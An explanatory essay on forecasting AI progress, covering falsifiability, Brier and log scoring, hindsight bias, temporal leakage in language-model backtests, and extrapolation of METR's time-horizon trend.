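# Forecasting Advances in AI: Hindsight, Safe Predictions and Bets on Outcomes That Cannot Be Tested

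## What makes a forecast checkable

A probabilistic forecast is a statement of how likely some future event is, in a form that people can later compare with what happened. Weather services issue such forecasts every day. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are newer, and governments, companies and researchers lean on them when they decide what to build, fund or prohibit. Many of these can never turn out wrong, so nobody learns anything from them. Compare three statements:

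- There will be more regulation of AI.
- An AI system will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025.
- AI will cause human extinction.

Only the benchmark forecast could be shown to be false. It is a real forecast, posted on social media by the user chatgpt21, about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects. After the year ended, the blogger jessicata marked it false in *2025 in AI predictions* because the highest score was 37.2%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The regulation statement cannot be shown to be false because it names no place or deadline, and some legislature will pass some rule about AI sooner or later. The extinction statement has no deadline either, so it stays open as long as people survive, and if it came true nobody would be around to mark it correct. Whether a dated version would be easier to check is in dispute.

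The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, built an account of science on this difference. He counted a system of statements as empirical only if experience could refute it, a property he called falsifiability. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, but no weather could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Popper insisted that an unfalsifiable statement can still be meaningful and may even be true. He also thought that laws of nature are more informative the more they prohibit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his demand that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. His model was Einstein's relativity, which implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, a very improbable result under the older physics. He complained that psychoanalysis, by contrast,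 could accommodate any human behaviour.

### The parts of a checkable forecast

To make a forecast checkable, a forecaster has to specify an event, a date, a probability, a source that settles the outcome, and a baseline to compare the forecast with.

Forecasts often describe events too vaguely to check. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) noticed that people with confident opinions will say "AIs will be as smart as PhDs" but not that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, because somebody could refute that. A number doesn't help much if nobody knows what it counts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about whether the relevant sense was lines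 of code written anywhere, code that big companies merge into their products, or economically useful code, since the forecast could be true in one sense and false in another.

The date or the particular system named in a forecast can decide the outcome on its own. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that a model in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No o-series model solved one that year. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. McLau's forecast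 missed, but it would have come true if it had not specified the year and the model.

The probability records how sure the forecaster was. Carlini asks for one so that people who turn out wrong can see whether they were confident or just guessing.

Forecasters call deciding what happened "resolving" a question, and careful ones write the rules for it before anyone knows the answer. Elon Musk named no test when he said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. AI's abilities were so uneven that jessicata could only call the prediction "mostly false".

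The baseline is what a person with no special knowledge would have forecast. It is usually the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that someone thinking of founding a startup might start with the success rate of startups in general, then look at the rate among startups their friends have founded. Without a baseline for comparison, a perfect record may be worthless. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a 100% hit rate is not impressive.

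How good a forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a comparison of box office forecasts. The crudest model predicts the average takings, $8.1 million, for every film. A less crude model also uses the number of screens and the amount of Google search traffic. Markets in which people bet on the receipts did only 6% better than this second model, but that is more impressive than it sounds because the number of screens is already a strong predictor of a film's takings.

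### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

McLau gave the event a 60% chance, and it did not happen in 2025. This does not refute the forecast, which also gave a 40% chance that the event would not happen. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 allows for both outcomes, so neither can contradict it.

Popper saw that probabilistic hypotheses threatened his whole criterion of falsifiability. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. The chance is tiny but not zero, so no finite series of tosses can logically contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Physicists still reject probabilistic hypotheses when the observed results would be extremely improbable under them. Popper called this "practical falsification" and held that it rests on a methodological decision to treat very improbable events as ruled out.

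A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast is exactly 0 or 1. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance we won't reach AGI by the end of next year", defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI capable of doing all jobs. If there is even one job that AI can't do on January 1, 2027, his forecast will have been wrong.

Probabilities in between have to be tested over many forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this was 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000, and most people would by then have made Popper's decision.

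### Calibration and scores

The simplest thing to check in a long record of forecasts is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, about 20% of those they give a 20% chance happen, and so on. Similarly, about 90% of the ranges they are 90% sure of should contain the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) examined 90% ranges given by his readers. One question asked what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. A range of 0 to 100% was certain to contain the answer, but the readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Carlini could therefore see that his readers were overconfident before the outcome was known.

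A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 60 of 200 events happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which events to expect. A second forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and far more useful. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this additional quality sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes.

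A scoring rule takes account of both in a single number. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, as it always does. Had the event not happened, the 70% forecast would have scored 0.49. Over the 200 events above, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 and the sharper one 0.09. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, flip the sign and sum over both outcomes, which doubles the size of the figures.)

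The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. It goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. With base 2 logarithms, the score is in bits. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores −0.51 and a 50% forecast scores −1, so the 70% forecast is better by about half a bit.

Both rules are what statisticians call strictly proper: forecasters who want the best expected score have to state exactly what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let *q* be the forecaster's true belief and *p* the number stated. The expected score is

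$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. For the log score the expectation is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which also peaks at *p* = *q*. Here is what a forecaster who believes 70% can expect from stating various numbers:

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Expected log score (bits) |
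|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability given to what happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of *p* would then expect a score of 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is largest at *p* = 1, so they would do best to claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery give this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper rule.

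The Brier score and the log score, both proper scoring rules, treat rare events differently. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year will take fifty years on average to arrive, and that until it does, people who say 2% will have a worse record than people who say 0%. If it arrives in the fiftieth year, the Brier totals are nearly equal, at 0.98 for the 2% forecaster and 1 for the 0% forecaster. The log score penalizes the 2% forecaster by about 7 bits in total and the 0% forecaster by infinitely many. Anyone who cares about small probabilities of very large events has a reason to look at the log score as well.

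Meteorologists account for the baseline by dividing a forecaster's improvement over it by the largest improvement possible. In the 200-event example, the sharper forecaster removes (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21, or 57%, of the baseline's error. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from gaming them fades as the number of forecasts grows.

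### Weighing two theories with one observation

Scores rank forecasters. A reader may care more about which of two pictures of the world an observation supports, and for that the tool is Bayes' rule. Its simplest form uses odds:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is under one theory, divided by how probable it is under the rival.

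Suppose an analyst gives 25% to the theory that AI progress will be fast and 75% to the theory that it will be slow, which is odds of 1 to 3. Some AI system has an 80% chance of passing a named benchmark score by a named date on the fast theory, and a 20% chance on the slow theory. If a system passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds become 4 to 3, and the analyst should raise the fast theory to 57%. If no system passes, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the fast theory drops to about 8%. Suppose instead that the analyst observes a new AI regulation somewhere, which had a 99% chance on the fast theory and a 98% chance on the slow one. The ratio is then 1.01, and the fast theory moves from 25% to 25.2%.

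The log score measures the same thing. When a system passes the benchmark, the fast theory outscores the slow one by log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.2 = 2 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### Markets, tournaments and superforecasters

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price serves as a forecast of roughly 70%. A trader who thinks the probability is 80% expects to make ten cents per contract by buying, and buying pushes the price up. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026.

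Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities on a common list of questions, without having to trade, and the organisers rank them by a scoring rule. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a Cup each season in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Other tournaments cover only AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results from an earlier contest that ranked 413 entrants on their forecasts of benchmark scores and other measures of AI progress.

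Superforecasters are generalists with top records in past tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term through his work in ACE, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2010. These forecasters' records come mostly from short-range questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious ("there will be conflicts") and the occasional lucky hit. It also cites his later paper, in which experts forecasting slow-moving variables 25 years ahead earned a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. Slow-moving variables seldom change, so this score means little unless it is compared with the score of someone who always predicted no change.

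AI forecasters are now usually compared with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, while GPT-4.5 had a score of 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The gap had probably closed within a year, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the latest Metaculus Cup that Astral Codex Ten covers, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third.

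Alexander attributes a good deal of any such ranking to luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on fifty unrelated questions, their average Brier score will typically vary by about 0.026 in either direction by chance, which is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Some of that luck cancels out when forecasters answer the same questions, but on ForecastBench they did not. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters' answers are two years old and that today's models face completely different questions. He wants a proper competition instead. Hatch has a stake in the answer because he works at Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, but Gneiting and Raftery's work supports his objection. They hold that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, because some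 sets are easier to predict than others. Parity on ForecastBench therefore depends on how well the benchmark corrects for the difficulty of its questions.

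## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of a forecast

A forecaster's score means little if the forecaster already knew the outcome. This is easy to rule out when someone wrote the forecast down beforehand. It is much harder when people try to remember what they used to expect, or when researchers ask an AI system to "forecast" events from two years ago to avoid waiting for new ones. In these cases, knowledge of the outcome tends to influence the forecast, often without anyone noticing.

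### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in students in Israel. They read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence that stated an outcome as fact, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four got a false ending.

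| Outcome | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability from those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, as if the report were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Reading the outcome also changed how important the students thought particular facts were. Those who read that the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses at 5.8 out of 7 for importance, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won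 rated it at 4.1.

This is not obviously a mistake. As Fischhoff accepts, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has some reason to think they were stronger than the passage suggests. So in a second experiment he asked 80 students to read the passages with their endings and answer as they would have "had they not known the outcome". Their answers were still closer to those of people who knew the ending than to those of people who didn't.

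In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) looked for the same failure in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, without advance warning, the students had to recall these probabilities, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and then say which events they believed had happened.

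About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers for these events, in percentage points:

$$\text{remembered probability} = 54 + 0.37 \times \text{original probability}.$$

Someone who had said 20% would therefore typically remember saying about 61%. If the event happened, the original forecast had a poor Brier score of 0.64, while the remembered one would have scored 0.15.

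The effect was much weaker for events that the students thought had not happened. Only 57% of the students erred in the expected direction. A review of this research by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) says the bias grew with time for both kinds of event, but in the 1974 report it grew only for events that people believed had happened. For the other events, the share of students showing the bias fell from 64% to 51%.

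The same review reports that people couldn't compensate for the bias even after experimenters told them about it and asked them to. It recommends one question that may help: "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?"

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, two of which failed. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. The exact effect sizes from 1975 are therefore doubtful, but that is no reason to trust people's memories of what they predicted. Someone who says in 2026 that they saw ChatGPT coming may be sincere, but what they wrote before its release in November 2022 is much better evidence of what they expected.

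### Asking a language model to forget

Ideally, researchers would test a language model's forecasting by asking it about the future and waiting for the outcomes. Many instead run a backtest, in which they ask the model to answer questions that have already resolved as of an earlier date. If information from after that date reaches the model, the test has temporal leakage.

Researchers can measure this better in models than in people, because a model whose training ended before an event has no information about it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared real with pretended ignorance in nine models, using up to 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. Li and colleagues told the models to use only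 what was known before January 1, 2023. Models that did this should have done about equally well on both sets, but the instruction removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%), perhaps because the training data contain so much about elections and wars.

This closely resembles Fischhoff's second experiment and had the same result. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Models specially trained in reasoning gave explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time, but their advantage on the older questions was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score).

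Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, had 0.204. On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Difficulty is therefore not the explanation, but DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions may not come entirely from having the answers in its training data. Data up to December also contain more information about how things stood in November, which helps even if the outcome itself is missing.

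### Three routes for leaks

Leakage can happen even if nobody asks the model to forget anything. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) reviewed published backtests and found that some questions could be answered just by knowing that they had already resolved. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the question could be included in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

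When a dataset includes only questions that have already resolved, a distant deadline can reveal the answer. One dataset covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, so it could include a question such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve so early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of this dataset consisted of events that resolved early, which required no forecasting, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for a similar reason.

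Questions written afterwards from news reports contain other clues to the outcome. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, and in more detail than anyone would have thought to ask about beforehand, so a very specific question suggests that the event occurred. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Even weak classifiers reached accuracies above 80% on that dataset's yes-or-no questions.

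Search engines can also leak the outcome into a forecast. Forecasting systems usually look things up, and testers try to exclude later information by filtering results by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filtering on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches, restricted to pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself). On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

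Some pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles contained no later information itself, but it appeared beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. What a page left out could also reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which gave away the answer to a question about a war by 2024.

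El Lahib and colleagues then had a model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, with different sets of pages to read:

| What the model could read | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 0.129 |
| Pages with a major leak, including those that revealed the answer | 0.108 |
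| For comparison: always saying 50% | 0.25 |

The model was barely better than someone who answers 50% to every question when it was given leak-free pages, but it looked like an excellent forecaster when the pages leaked the answer. Google had found at least one page containing the answer for each of the 93 questions, so leaks would improve the average score on a whole benchmark by less. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, though its grades agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample of 134 documents.

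Deleting pages that reveal the outcome may not be enough, because a search engine's current ranking of older pages can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though hardly anyone outside the field would have been looking for it then.

The remaining way for knowledge of the outcome to get into a forecast is through training data from after the model's stated cutoff. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users when a model's knowledge runs out, and they don't guarantee that nothing later got in. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 at first denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was in November, it gave the correct date, November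 15. They concede that this could have been a good guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. The release date is a safer limit, because a model can't have learned in training about anything that happened after its release.

A model's recall can also end before its official cutoff. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models only a month and asked for the outcome that followed, to find when their recall ended. This point varied by 22 months between companies and came up to eight months before the reported cutoff. In another test, Jia gave the models real economic data labelled with a date 66 months off. For all six models from 2026, pessimism depended more on the labelled date than on the data. When data from another time was labelled autumn 2008, they tended to forecast trouble.

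### Measuring a leak

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in their training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older questions, because they had more information about the world as it was near their cutoffs. An auditor would have mistaken this difference for leakage.

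Zhang and Stadie also proved that backtest scores alone can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, however many questions there are. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 on old questions might have scored 0.10 without leaks, or leaks might have improved its score from 0.20.

A small leak can do a lot of damage. Let *h* be the forecast that the model would have made honestly, and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *h* to *y*. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*), so the Brier score becomes

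$$(1-w)^2 (h-y)^2.$$

If *w*, the weight that a forecast gives to the known outcome, is one half, the squared-error score is a quarter of what it would be without that knowledge. For an event that happened, a forecast of 40% made without knowing the outcome scores 0.36. Moving that forecast halfway to the outcome makes it 70%, which scores 0.09. Full knowledge would bring the score to 0, so the halfway forecast gets 75% of the possible improvement.

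An auditor can measure a leak by looking for a sudden jump in the model's scores at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. The auditor can also compare the model with a similar one that can't have been trained on the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leaks they created. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text), except that only one copy's documents stated how the events had turned out. That copy's advantage on the Brier score rose from nothing, when no documents revealed a question's answer, to 0.063 when 64 did.

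GPT-5.5 was the one clear case of a leak among commercial models. Its advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models had looked suspicious on the usual check, but the better methods found no significant leak in any of them. These methods could easily have missed a leak smaller than about 0.05. Where auditors can estimate how much a leak inflates a model's performance on average, they can add that amount back to the Brier score. The change at the cutoff can differ from this average. In the test with planted leaks, the change was 0.052 and the true average inflation was only 0.024.

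Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found a similar problem with tests of memory. They gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Pure guessing would score 0.5 on their measure, but some models that couldn't have known most of the answers scored as high as 0.64 because they had picked up general associations with dates and periods. An auditor who expected 0.5 would have mistaken this for memory. When the baseline was instead models with no access to the outcomes, six of seven modern models did show signs of memory.

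Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to stop leaks during the forecast. They break a model's explanation into claims, check when each became public, and base the final forecast only on the claims that pass. They also estimate how much each claim influenced the answer. With ordinary date-filtered search, leaked claims accounted for 4.7% to 13.1% of the influence, depending on the model. Checking the claims cut this share by 83–89% and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015. But the check covers only what the model writes down, and the model that writes the final forecast can still draw on its memory. Given Li and colleagues' finding about clean explanations, a low score on this measure doesn't prove that a forecast is free of leaks.

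### Why the 2016 survey looked prophetic

People who read old forecasts also know the outcome, and they can use it to decide which forecasts to remember. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), gives an example that nearly fooled him. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Seven years later, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened. They had expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, and in his judgement that was exactly when it did. He counted six milestones that the experts had put too early and six that they had put too late. (The dates in his table put at least seven too early, but the picture is much the same.)

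In the summer of 2022, Grace asked a new panel of about 740 experts the same questions. This time Alexander found nine milestones that had come earlier than expected and none that had come later or on time. The experts thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the experts had predicted were four to ten years away.

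Alexander's explanation is that many experts were saying how hard a task sounded rather than forecasting a date. If a fairly hard task always sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If it then happens in 2023, the first group looks prescient and the second looks foolish, though both had the same thought. His figures partly support this. Between the surveys, the answers would have moved by zero years if the experts had stuck to their dates, and by six if they had kept the task the same number of years away. The median change was three. The 2016 experts also contradicted themselves. Their median answer was 2061 when Grace asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation.

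Some of the contrast comes from when he did the grading. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so all nine milestones that had been reached by 2023 had to have come earlier than forecast. Stronger evidence against the 2022 panel is that eight of the nine came at a time to which the experts had given less than a 10% chance. If the experts had been well calibrated, this should have happened for only about three of the 32 milestones. But these are not eight separate mistakes, because one product accounts for five of them.

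The 2016 panel's forecasts also look less accurate than they did in 2023. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis this year, so that date looks about forty years too late. The 2022 panel said 2037, which was also wrong but much closer.

Selection works across people as well as across years. If 400 people each pick one of the next twenty years at random, about 20 of them will get the year of some breakthrough exactly right, and they are the ones who will get attention. Contestants in forecasting competitions can exploit this. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who faces many questions that depend on an evenly balanced election. If the forecaster treats one candidate's victory as certain, they have about a 50% chance of an outstanding score, and a much better chance of finishing first than a rival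 who reports honest probabilities. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted trying to win rather than to get each probability right.

### A procedure for keeping the outcome out

None of the following steps is difficult, but they have to come before the outcome.

1. Publish each forecast with a date that the forecaster can't alter. If the text has to stay secret for a while, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone changes a single character. Jia did this with the plan for the tests of hindsight in models. For an AI forecaster, record the exact version of the model and save the pages it read.

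2. Never edit the wording. Corrections and changes of mind go underneath, with their own dates. Check also that the event hasn't already happened, since the authors of one AI scenario later marked one of their own predictions as already true when they published it.

3. Keep every forecast, including the failures, and give the score for the whole list. A forecaster who made 40 predictions and shows the best five has shown almost nothing.

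4. Fix the test date in advance and use only questions whose every possible answer could be known by then. In a test at the end of 2026, "by the end of 2026" is an acceptable deadline and "before 2030" is not, even if the event has already happened.

Breaking the last rule by grading an early yes before the other questions resolve can make an overconfident forecaster look better than a calibrated one. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten AI milestones "before 2030", and three of them will happen, one by the end of 2026. Anyone who grades only the resolved question at the end of 2026 will give this perfectly calibrated forecaster a Brier score of 0.49, and will give someone who said 100% to all ten a perfect 0. In 2030, when all ten questions have resolved, the calibrated forecaster will have a score of 0.21 and the other one 0.70.

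## Forecasting AI one to three years ahead, and how well it has gone

People who forecast AI one to three years ahead find out fairly soon whether they were right. Most of them take a trend that researchers have measured for several years, extend it to the date they care about, and widen the range of their forecast to allow for things that could break the trend. A well-known example is the growth of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

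### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it from 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, takes eight hours. Professionals made over 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours, and the paper used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

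For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, that chance is 50%. Horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long, so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 80% of 12-minute tasks and about 20% of five-hour tasks.

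GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240).

### Extending the trend

If a horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Extending this by 20 months gives:

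| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

The long-run doubling time was seven months. A forecaster in March 2025 might also have considered a doubling time near four months, because Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress since 2024 seemed faster. The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's latest report, so a forecaster could have used it then only by luck.

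That report came out on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months requires a doubling every 4.2 months, so the seven-month trend was much too slow and the four-month trend was about right.

The comparison is rough, mainly because the tasks changed. METR had already revised its tasks once, in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this revision raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The November tasks seem to have changed the scale again. Counting back from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of 34 minutes in March 2025, about half of what METR had measured on the older tasks.

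The length of the longest tasks is also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62, and even 12 is well above the 7 hours that the slow trend gives.

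A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside this range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration since then may come from horizons passing through this range.

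The years a forecaster chooses to fit matter even more. In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and extending the three trends from there by a year gives 19, 37 and 93 hours respectively. The trend since 2024 would have been the worst guide to METR's 27 hours. In March 2025, however, the recent trend was a better guide than the long-run one.

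### Widening the range

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They got this range by perturbing their data 10,000 times, so it covers measurement error but not future changes in the trend. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from the difference between test tasks and real work.

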